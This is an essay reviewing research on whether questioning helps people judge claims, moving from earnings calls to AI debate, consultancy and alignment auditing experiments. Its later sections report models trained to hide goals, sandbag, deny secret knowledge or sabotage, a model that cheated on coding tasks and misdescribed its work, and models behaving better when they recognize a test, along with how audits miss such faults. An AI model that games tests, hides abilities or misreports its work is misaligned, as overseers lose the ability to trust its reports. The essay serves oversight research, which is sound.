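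It also matters whether the answers contain anything new. *Say It Again Sam* (Ang, 2017) summarizes research which found that calls produced more information when the words in managers' answers differed more from those in their presentations. But some companies try to keep the two alike. *Investor Relations and Firm Disclosures* (Lu) describes how investor-relations staff both help managers and investors understand each other and speak for the company, which can mean limiting answers to what the company has already disclosed.

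Share prices tend to fall after earnings calls on which analysts ask few or no questions. Over the next five days, these companies' returns were as much as 1.35 percentage points lower than those of similar companies, according to UT News' *Stocks Drop When No One Asks Questions During Earnings Calls, Study Shows* (2014). The researchers attribute this to investors being left knowing less than managers. Analysts may also stay away from companies that are already in trouble, in which case the trouble would explain the silence.

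None of these comparisons shows what analysts would have learned by spending the same hour on the accounts. Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto come closer in *Do Conference Calls Affect Analysts' Forecasts?*, which compares earnings announcements with and without a call. Forecasts improved more when there was a call, and analysts with weaker records gained the most. These analysts may have missed things in the documents that managers then pointed out on the call, much as an engineer can direct a reviewer to the right page of a report.

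### When questions help

The students making predictions and the financial analysts both read the records first and then heard answers to questions the questioners had chosen. But when an interviewed student said "I work hard", the interviewer could not check the claim before making the prediction. A manager who gives a figure for unfilled orders knows that analysts can compare it with last quarter's figure and with the next report. Analysts would soon notice if a manager answered at random, but the student interviewers did not notice random answers because almost any answer was believable.

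Prior knowledge can help a questioner decide what to ask or recognize a false answer. The analysts could see what the remarks had left out, so they knew where to probe. The police trainees had a fact to compare with the suspect's story. The students' best piece of knowledge, the earlier GPA, was a good basis for predicting a grade, but it didn't suggest a question or expose a false answer, and they learned it only after the interview.

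Planning probably matters more than identical wording. That would reconcile the advantage of fixed questions with the success of the police trainees, who had to respond to what the suspect said but also followed a plan. They knew which explanations to rule out, when to reveal the evidence, and what contradiction to look for. An unstructured interviewer can keep asking until the answers fit a first impression. No study here measured the value of follow-up itself, which would require giving one group a set list of questions and another group the same list with freedom to follow up.

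Experience helped less than learning a method. The professionals in Bond and DePaulo's review had spent years around liars but were no better than other people at spotting them, perhaps because they seldom found out when they had been wrong. The police trainees who did well were beginners who had learned a specific technique.

A skilled questioner also needs the freedom to ask. Roelofsen found that analysts soften their tone when a company has bad news, and suggests they do so to stay on good terms with its managers and with clients who own the shares. Analysts may also save their best questions for private conversations, because competitors are listening. In *Individual analysts’ stock recommendations, earnings forecasts, and the informativeness of conference call*, Mayew, Sethuraman and Venkatachalam (2020) note that analysts with favorable views of a company tend to get better access to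 its managers. Companies can also choose whose questions to take, and those that call mostly on optimistic analysts tend to report worse results later.

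## Do people judge an AI's claims better when they can question it?

The students, police trainees and analysts all questioned other people. An evaluator, the person who decides whether an AI's claim is true, may face a harder job, because the AI can know far more than the evaluator and argue well for a wrong answer. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person pick the winner. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the honest side should usually win.

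Researchers have since tested the idea on questions with known answers. The most direct test of whether it helps to let the evaluator ask questions comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

### How consultancy and debate work

The questions in the experiment are about old science-fiction stories, typically around 5,000 words each. The AI can read the story, but the evaluator sees only the question and two possible answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one.

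In a consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer:

1. The researchers pick the answer at random, so it is wrong about half the time. The evaluator knows which answer the AI is defending, but not whether it is right.
2. The AI, called the consultant, writes an argument of up to 300 words, with quotations from the story.
3. Someone asks the consultant about the argument, and it replies with another. This happens twice, so the consultant writes three arguments in all.
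4. The evaluator chooses an answer and says how confident they are, up to 95 percent.

In a debate, two copies of the same AI defend opposing answers over three rounds. In each round, they write at the same time, up to 150 words each, and from the second round they can attack each other's earlier arguments. Both formats have a limit of 900 words, so the evaluator reads about the same amount in each.

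A program checks every quotation against the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The evaluator sees exact matches in green and other quotations in yellow, and is told to trust only the green ones. This makes it hard for an AI to pass off invented quotations as real, though it can still mislead by choosing real ones selectively.

Khan and colleagues ran each format in a fixed and an interactive version:

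| Format | Who argues | Who asks questions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed debate | Two AIs | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | Two AIs | The person who decides | A person |
| Fixed consultancy | One AI | Another AI | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | One AI | The person who decides | A person |

In the fixed consultancy, the evaluator reads a finished transcript that includes questions asked by another AI. Comparing the two kinds of consultancy therefore shows whether a person's own questions work better than an AI's. Only the comparison between the two kinds of debate tests questioning against no questioning.

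Accuracy in debate is simply the share of right verdicts. In consultancy, the researchers average the results for honest and dishonest consultants:

accuracy = ½ × (share right when the consultant is right + share right when the consultant is wrong)

By believing every consultant, an evaluator would get all the honest cases right and all the dishonest ones wrong, scoring 50 percent, the same as guessing.

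### Where did Eddie explain isotopes?

One question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a story about a boy named Eddie. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes on a hike with him. In the right answer, they look for uranium, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike.

The AI defending the wrong answer quoted Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive by putting small pieces of them into an atomic pile. Eddie does say this in the story, but at dinner, after the hike. The opposing AI pointed this out in the second round and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. In its last argument, the first AI argued instead that Teena keeps learning throughout the story, which doesn't show that she had a lesson on the hike.

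The right answer is clear from the transcript of this debate, even though nobody questioned the two AIs. Suppose instead that the evaluator had only one AI, a consultant defending the wrong answer, and could question it. To find the mistake, the evaluator would have to ask where Eddie was when he gave the explanation, or who else was listening. But the consultant has already said that Eddie was on the hike, so the evaluator has no obvious reason to ask. A more natural question would be what else Eddie taught Teena. The consultant could then produce another real quotation from the same dinner, which would make the wrong answer look even better.

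### Interjecting made no difference in debates

Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from 21 people on 47 questions. In debates, these people were right 88 percent of the time, whether they read a finished transcript or interjected between rounds. The researchers were surprised that interjecting didn't improve accuracy, because someone who interjects can steer the debate toward whatever still seems unclear.

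The researchers saw no significant difference in evaluators' accuracy between the fixed and interactive consultancies. Across both versions, evaluators were right 78 percent of the time. For comparison, on a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and its two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

The statistical tests are weak evidence that evaluators' own questions helped a little in consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy had a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least that large) of 0.001 in the fixed versions and 0.048 in the interactive ones. If each format had about the same number of judgments, those values correspond to leads of roughly 11 and 7 percentage points. Since accuracy in debate was the same in both versions, evaluators may have been about 4 points more accurate in consultancies where they asked their own questions,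 but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The identical scores in debate also don't rule out a modest effect. With about 240 judgments in each format, interjecting could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to 6 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the same people and questions appear repeatedly.

Questioning also had little room to help, because the fixed debates had already brought judges' accuracy most of the way to that expected of people who could read the whole story. In earlier research, such readers answered 89 percent of similar questions correctly, and Khan and colleagues expected them to do better than that on the questions the team had selected.

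The result looks slightly worse for questioning under the equal-time rule. An evaluator who interjects has to think of a question and then wait, usually 30 to 60 seconds, while the AIs write the next round. Someone with a finished transcript could use that time to reread it.

The time might be better spent collecting verdicts from more people. When the researchers combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Each person had read a separately written debate on the question, so combining their verdicts also made up for debates in which the honest side argued badly.

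AI evaluators did worse when they could interject. On a larger set of 400 questions, three models judged debates less accurately when an AI had questioned the debaters than when nobody had.

### Better arguers help in a debate and hurt in a consultancy

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive without retraining them. The AI wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model, which hadn't seen the story either, picked the most convincing one. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, was the evaluator in most of these tests.

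The evaluator became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. The extra skill helped debaters more when they had the right answer, but helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong one. The researchers suggest that this happened with consultants because training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so their arguments for wrong ones had more room to improve.

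A smaller test with people partly supports this. When weaker models argued, people found the consultants less convincing and judged the debates less accurately. This test used different questions, so the comparison is loose.

If the pattern holds for people, evaluators who rely on questioning a single AI will do worse as AIs get better at arguing. The models in these tests are all about three years old, and current models are far more capable.

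The quotations seem to have been more useful than the arguments around them. AI evaluators were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate when they saw quotations with arguments, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Most answers to a live question are explanations, so an evaluator may do better to ask the AI for evidence than for an explanation.

### When people do the arguing

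An earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of stories but had people do the arguing. Of the 19 participants, 12 were students on New York University's debate team. Evaluators could ask questions both in debates and in consultancies, which have no opponent. They were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, so adding an opponent raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

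The debates were also shorter, averaging 68 percent of the length of the consultancies, and the evaluators saw 61 percent as much text from the story. An opponent therefore helped people reach better verdicts from less evidence, presumably because the evidence was better chosen.

Evaluators could stop whenever they liked, and the scoring rule made them pay for each extra round:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

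To get the best average score, an evaluator should ask for another round only if it is likely to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty, measured as entropy. Someone who is 70 percent sure has about 0.88 bits left, so another round could well be worthwhile. Someone who is 99.5 percent sure has less than 0.05 bits left and should stop.

In a third of the debates that evaluators got wrong, they had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer their final reasoning. A person who controls the questioning can cut it short, which can't happen with a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly to avoid this problem.

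The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy format until June. By then the participants were more practiced, which should have helped consultancy if practice had any effect.

When GPT-4 replaced the human arguers, debate and consultancy worked equally well. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet as good as a person at deceiving an evaluator or exposing an opponent's mistakes, or that they hadn't found the best instructions for it. Khan and colleagues' later results fit this explanation. With a newer model and the most persuasive of 16 arguments, they found a 10-point gap between debate and consultancy, the same as with human arguers.

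### Claude Opus 4.5 as the arguer

The story experiments use questions that evaluators know nothing about. In real oversight, people often start with an opinion, which may be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this situation using claims about science and technology, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments.

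Each participant chose between a true claim and a false one, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through a debate or a consultancy, and then chose again. One pair of claims was about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for research into them and lost interest when they proved unviable.

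In the debate group, 92 people read recorded debates and could not ask anything. The 80 people in the consultancy group used a chat platform and appear to have typed their own questions. The study therefore compared a fixed debate with a live consultancy. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Fixed debate | Live consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
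| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Started wrong and switched | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Started right and switched | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

About 43 percent of people changed their minds after a live consultancy, compared with 25 percent after a debate. But 83 percent of the changes after a debate were corrections, compared with only 47 percent after a consultancy. This share of corrections is p in the formula for changed verdicts, and no court study could measure it. By that formula, debate raises accuracy by 16 points (f = 0.25, p = 0.83), while consultancy lowers it by about 2.5 points (f = 0.43, p = 0.47), which is well within the range of chance.

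The debate group had more room to improve because, by chance, it started 10 points behind. A group that starts below 50 percent can also improve just because some people guess again. The final scores are only 9 points apart, which could be chance with groups this small. The changes in people's answers are stronger evidence. After a debate, people who started with the wrong answer were three times as likely to switch as people who started with the right one. If people had only been guessing again, they would have switched at about the same rate whether they started out right or wrong.

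In the consultancies, people who started out wrong switched about as often as people who started out right (41 and 44 percent). This would happen if many people came to believe the consultant, who was equally likely to be defending either claim. People also became much more confident. An overseer who judged the sessions by how sure people felt afterward would have preferred the consultancies, even though they did not improve accuracy.

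AI evaluators also seemed to defer to the consultant. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the correct general belief, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent after a consultancy. When it started from the false belief, its accuracy rose from 11 to 21 percent. It moved toward the consultant's side in both cases.

The study can't show whether the questions did any harm. Unlike the debates, the consultancies had live questions and no opponent. People who read a consultant's arguments without asking anything might have done just as badly, or worse.

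Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room. In groups of two to four people, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who talked with two AIs instead, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a gain that could be chance. This is another case in which a live exchange after a fixed document made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate, although these conversations weren't interviews with an expert.

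Carro and colleagues based part of their design on a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and separated people who began with mainstream views from those who began as skeptics. Accuracy improved less in that study than in the newer experiment, but it started higher. The newer experiment used less familiar topics, on which people were likely to hold weaker opinions. Its larger gains may therefore not carry over to subjects that evaluators feel strongly about, which could easily include an AI company's safety record.

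### Why an opponent helps more than a question

An opponent who has read the story knows what to bring up, but the evaluator has to guess. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case that people got wrong. In 74 percent of the consultancies among them, the evaluator had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In only 14 percent, the evaluator had accepted the answer of a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. Most of the mistakes therefore happened because people asked for evidence against the consultant's answer and didn't get it, rather than because they were especially gullible.

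The evaluators also couldn't tell what it meant when no such evidence appeared, because an honest consultant with none to show can look exactly like a dishonest one who is hiding it. Unlike the police trainees, they had no evidence of their own to check the answers against, only the quotations the consultant chose to give them.

Most mistakes in debates had a different cause. In 67 percent of them, the honest AI had used its evidence badly, for example by missing a quotation that would have settled the question. It is hard for an evaluator to ask for a passage without knowing that it exists, though questions could still send the AI back to look again. Failure to answer an evaluator's question played a part in only 5 percent of these mistakes, so better answers to the questions people did ask wouldn't have helped much.

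Another possible explanation is that extra turns help a persuasive liar. The AIs had instructions to answer questions "in a way that most supports your argument", and they learned from each question what the evaluator was unsure about. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, 52 percent of the mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

But Khan and colleagues found that AI evaluators became more accurate as consultancies got longer, up to six rounds, and that consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if extra turns mostly helped liars. The researchers suspect that the questions made the evaluators less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant told them. Longer debates did not make evaluators more accurate.

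The evidence therefore supports the first explanation better. In a debate, the opponent has usually raised the important objections, so a novice's questions add little. In a consultancy, nobody else will raise them, so the novice's questions may help somewhat, though less than an opponent would.

This matters for reading system cards, which usually come without an opposing brief. The most relevant test would compare how well people judge one AI's argument alone with how well they judge the same argument followed by a person's questions. None of the three experiments made that comparison with human evaluators, because even the fixed consultancies contained an AI's questions. The nearest evidence comes from the tests of longer consultancies, where the first round is just an argument and later rounds add questions and answers. These tests suggest that questioning helps, but an AI did both the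 asking and the judging, and the longer sessions also gave it more text to read, which may explain some of the gain.

Questioning an AI developer may still help an overseer, even though the scores in debate were identical, because the evaluators in debate already had a well-informed opponent challenging the claims for them. The results suggest that an overseer would gain more from someone with full access to the evidence and a reason to attack the developer's case than from a chance to ask questions.

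### What these tasks leave out

The evaluators could interject only twice in three rounds, while a lawyer at the Supreme Court faces dozens of questions. The evaluators were also unfamiliar with the subject. An experienced auditor who had a whole day and knew well how AI tests go wrong might ask much better questions.

The experiments also make consultants dishonest half the time, while a developer's staff are probably right far more than half the time. Suppose an evaluator correctly accepts 90 percent of true claims and correctly rejects 66 percent of false ones, which averages to the 78 percent that people scored in consultancy. If only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, this evaluator will catch 33 of them but will also reject 95 true ones. Overall accuracy will be about 89 percent, whereas someone who believed every claim would get 95 percent. The questioning could still be worthwhile if a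 false claim can do great damage, but a score from an experiment with equal numbers of true and false claims doesn't show whether it is.

Every evaluator in these experiments also started with a clear question and two possible answers, whereas overseers often have to work out what to ask. A reviewer reading a long risk report, for example, has to notice that a test is missing before asking about it. If an engineer mentions the missing test in passing, that may be the most useful thing the reviewer learns from the conversation. The experiments didn't measure this benefit of live questioning.

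Consultants and debaters in the story experiments could only choose among existing passages, but a developer's staff can run a new test in response to a question.

The evidence was also unusually easy to check, because a program could confirm whether a sentence was in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, an AI defending a wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the evaluator would have no way to tell. Carro and colleagues had no such program, but the claims in their study were simple factual ones that anyone with the right source could check.

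Most importantly, the AIs in these experiments argued about spaceships, uranium and supersonic jets, never about themselves. An overseer may need to know whether a model is hiding an ability or would act differently if it thought nobody was watching. The answer isn't written in any story, and an overseer who questions the model about its own behavior can't be sure it is answering honestly.

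## Can auditors find a model's hidden faults by questioning it?

An auditor can learn from a model's answers about itself without believing them, because the answers are also samples of the model's behavior. For example, if a model flatters the auditor while denying that it flatters people, the auditor can see the fault despite the denial.

### Blind tests with planted faults

To measure how well auditors can find faults by questioning a model, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In a blind test, often called an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team then checks the findings against the fault it planted.

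Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret goal of earning high marks from the automated scorer used in training, even where the scorer rewarded bad answers. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong. Three teams could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and all three found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

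A single team may have failed for other reasons, such as less skill. The winners also had more to read because they had the training data, a kind of document that readers of a system card never see.

An AI auditor can repeat the same auditing game without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI with all three kinds of access found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. It did best when it could search the training data and examine the model's internals. In one attempt, it saw signs in the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

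In a harder test from the UK AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models. Two hid some of their ability on certain tests, and the other three were sound but had odd habits that could arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and model internals, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had flagged all three sound models and missed one of the faulty ones. Calling every model sound, without asking anything, would have been correct for three of the five.

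The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and they got two right. Retraining on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both faulty models. But it sometimes improved the sound models too, so the auditors still struggled to tell faulty models from sound ones. In an easier practice game, where the first team had made little effort to fool anyone, conversation and transcripts mostly worked.

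### Direct questions and indirect ones

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying knowing it. One model had learned the user's gender. It said it had no information when asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", but when people asked it about health or daily life, its advice consistently fit one gender.

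A small AI auditor then tried to guess each secret from a single exchange. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on two of the three kinds of secret when it could write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model finish. Information from the model's internals helped less. Cywiński and colleagues say a conversation of several turns might also have uncovered the secrets, but they did not test this.

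Sheshadri and colleagues tested longer conversations. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 faults, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses at the fault and succeeded if any of them was right.

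| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | 35.5% |
| Also read records of earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| Also adjust the model's internals to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Also have another AI write many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also have another AI write many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Conversation alone reliably exposed faults such as flattery and self-promotion, because the models showed them in ordinary replies. The two best tools used only the model's text inputs and outputs, so they were closer to large-scale questioning than to examining the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of easier models and did little for the rest. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

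This doesn't contradict the result of the first game, because none of these auditors could search the training data. The success rates overstate how well a real auditor would do. A real auditor doesn't get ten guesses, and because all 56 models had a fault, no auditor here could lose points for accusing a model without one, which was the UK team's most common mistake.

Some faults appear only in situations that an auditor is unlikely to think of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for these faults by lightly retraining a model on examples of a suspected behavior. This showed whether the model already had the behavior, even when standard tests did not, and didn't require knowing what would trigger it. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

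### Reading old conversations or holding new ones

The second row of the table comes close to testing documents against live questioning. Both groups of auditors could talk to the model, but one could also read summaries and transcripts of 50 earlier conversations with it. The group with these records did slightly worse, even though reading them didn't count toward the limit on how much an auditor could write.

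Auditors who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. In half of these runs, they asked about ideas from the records that auditors without records almost never raised, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. A human reviewer who starts with a developer's report could likewise be drawn toward the risks the developer had in mind.

The records did help with some faults. Auditors who had them identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 of 64 without them. But auditors with the records caught the models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 of 64 without them. The earlier conversations came from a fixed set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage, so their value depended on whether those scenarios brought out the fault.

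### What an AI allows that a lawyer does not

An auditor can save a conversation with a model, ask one follow-up question, then return to the saved point and ask another, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. A justice can't take back a clumsy question to a lawyer. The police trainees also had only one chance to reveal their evidence to a suspect, so they had to time it well. An auditor can reveal the evidence in one branch of the conversation, withhold it in another, and compare the model's two accounts.

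An auditor can also ask the same question thousands of times to see how often a model gives a bad answer.

Researchers could use resetting to measure the value of follow-up questions, which none of the studies of human interviews isolated. They could pair identical copies of an AI auditor with identical copies of a model, give half the auditors a fixed list of questions, and let the others choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Anthropic already uses identical starting points to measure how much a tool helps its auditors.

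The most widely described automated auditor is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, it has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three AI models take part:

1. One model acts as the auditor. It receives a short scenario, invents the details, and plays the users and the software that the tested model deals with.
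2. The tested model responds. If it declines to misbehave, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach (Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*).
3. A third model reads every branch and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception. Users should first check separate scores for the audit itself, since the auditor may have failed to set up a coherent scenario (Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*).

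In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results to date on its automated behavioral audit. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall but better than Claude Mythos 5. These results rank the models but don't give failure rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models because they depend on how many scenarios invite a particular kind of misbehavior.

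Using models to audit others from the same family is also risky. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the AI evaluators used for that card came from the same family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models from the results, and he classified all five correctly.

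Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually scored the individual conversations correctly, but the averages hid the worst ones, partly because even the benign models behaved erratically. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by opening the highest-scoring conversations. These models had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about subtler saboteurs.

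A system card mostly gives its readers summaries and averages, and in this audit those missed two of the three saboteurs. Bowman needed only to see the conversations Petri had already run, not to question the models further.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time an auditor tests it, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

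(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

If the true rate were any higher than this, a record that clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above about 14% |
| 181 | Above about 1.6% |
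| 362 | Above about 0.8% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% |

After 20 conversations without a failure, an auditor still can't rule out that the model fails one time in eight. Some faults are much rarer. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found problems such as getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000 responses, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary responses. Petri is meant to reduce that number by creating situations in which misbehavior is more likely.

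The formula also assumes that each trial is independent. *Petri 2.0* tested each model in 362 conversations, but these covered only 181 scenarios, each run by two different auditors. If a fault always appeared in certain scenarios and never in others, the second run would add no information, and 362 conversations without the fault would rule out only rates above 1.6 percent. However, Petri improvises many of the details, and *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that this makes repeated runs of "the same" scenario hard to compare. The two runs of each scenario are therefore only partly independent.

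A clean record also depends on the scoring. If the scoring model misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 0.2 percent. This limit applies only to the kinds of conversation in the audit, so 3,000 conversations about sabotage give almost no evidence about whether a model gives bad medical advice.

### When a few follow-ups beat thousands of fixed questions

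If a model had a fault on one of 1,024 topics, an auditor working through a fixed list would need about 512 questions on average to find it. If each answer showed which half of the remaining topics contained the fault, an auditor who chose each question based on the previous answer would need ten, because halving 1,024 topics ten times leaves one.

Follow-up questions help an auditor only if the model's earlier answers hint at where the fault is. If the model behaves normally until someone reaches the exact topic that reveals the fault, an answer about any other topic rules out only that topic. An auditor who can follow up then has no advantage over one working through a fixed list of questions.

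One AuditBench fault shows how a hint can help auditors choose their questions. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Auditors limited to conversation rarely found this, since they had no reason to pose as Anthropic staff. When a tool had the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model repeatedly wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. Auditors with this tool then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. They identified the fault in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

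An auditor can also use follow-up questions to keep pursuing a wrong idea. Anthropic found that its AI auditors tended to fixate on their early theories. When it ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate in the first auditing game rose from 13 to 42 percent. Pooling may have helped mainly by giving the auditors more tries, since four independent attempts with a 13 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 43 percent of the time.

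Auditors looking for a fault nobody has described yet do better to ask a few questions, each based on the answers so far, than to ask many, provided that something in the answers points toward the fault. One clear example is then enough to show that the fault exists. Asking many questions is better for estimating how often a known fault occurs, because that requires a count.

### What models report about themselves

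The AuditBench models often confessed when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. A denial may therefore show only how a model was trained to answer. Confessions can mislead too. When the researchers adjusted the models' internals to encourage honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditors wasted time investigating those faults.

Models can also be wrong about themselves even when they haven't been trained to keep secrets. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. They generally knew the family but not the version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also gave their own abilities similar ratings, and letting models test themselves barely changed their estimates. These were quick experiments, but they suggest that a model's claim that it can't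 do something dangerous is poor evidence that it can't.

Repeating the questions doesn't show whether a model's answers are true. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rated its own circumstances very consistently across repeated interviews, but most often raised the concern that its self-reports might not be valid. It said it might answer positively only because of its training. If so, it would give the same positive answer however many times it was interviewed. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

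Statements about finished work are easier to check because the questioner can compare them with the work itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described giving Fable 5.2 programming tasks with a tempting way to cheat. Fable's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grading software of flagging honest work. But the numbers in the code were different from the ones Fable had described.

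### When a model recognizes a test

A clean record is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognized the test. In one task, peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

If a model cheats 34 percent of the time, an auditor would see 20 clean trials in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts. If it cheats 7 percent of the time, the auditor would see them in almost a quarter of attempts. The auditor could easily mistake those clean trials for good behavior, even though the same model would cheat in a third of similar tasks without the warning. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

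Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and misinforming it about the test's purpose made them worse. The extra line may have had such a large effect on Fable 5.2 because it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence.

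Models are recognizing tests more often. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In Anthropic's audits, an AI investigator examines the tested model's internals for signs that recognizing a test influenced what the model did. It found such signs in 32 percent of conversations with Opus 5, 35 percent with Mythos 5.1, 36 percent with Opus 5.5, and 43 percent with Mythos 5.2, the latest of the four. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the Mythos 5.2 system card doesn't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

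How much test recognition weakens an audit depends on which tests the model recognizes. Suppose an auditor has 3,000 clean conversations and discards 43 percent of them as unreliable. The remaining 1,710 are still enough to rule out failure rates above about 0.18 percent, not much worse than before, as long as the model's ability to recognize a test is unrelated to whether the test would tempt it to misbehave. But if the model recognizes exactly the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave, the remaining conversations will be clean however often it misbehaves in real use, and running more of them won't help.

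Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages, which cut Claude models' recognition of tests by a median of 47 percent. The changes may have weakened the tests, because some models no longer noticed the opportunities to misbehave. A later addition, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs the audit inside the same software the model uses in real work, so the auditor has to invent less.

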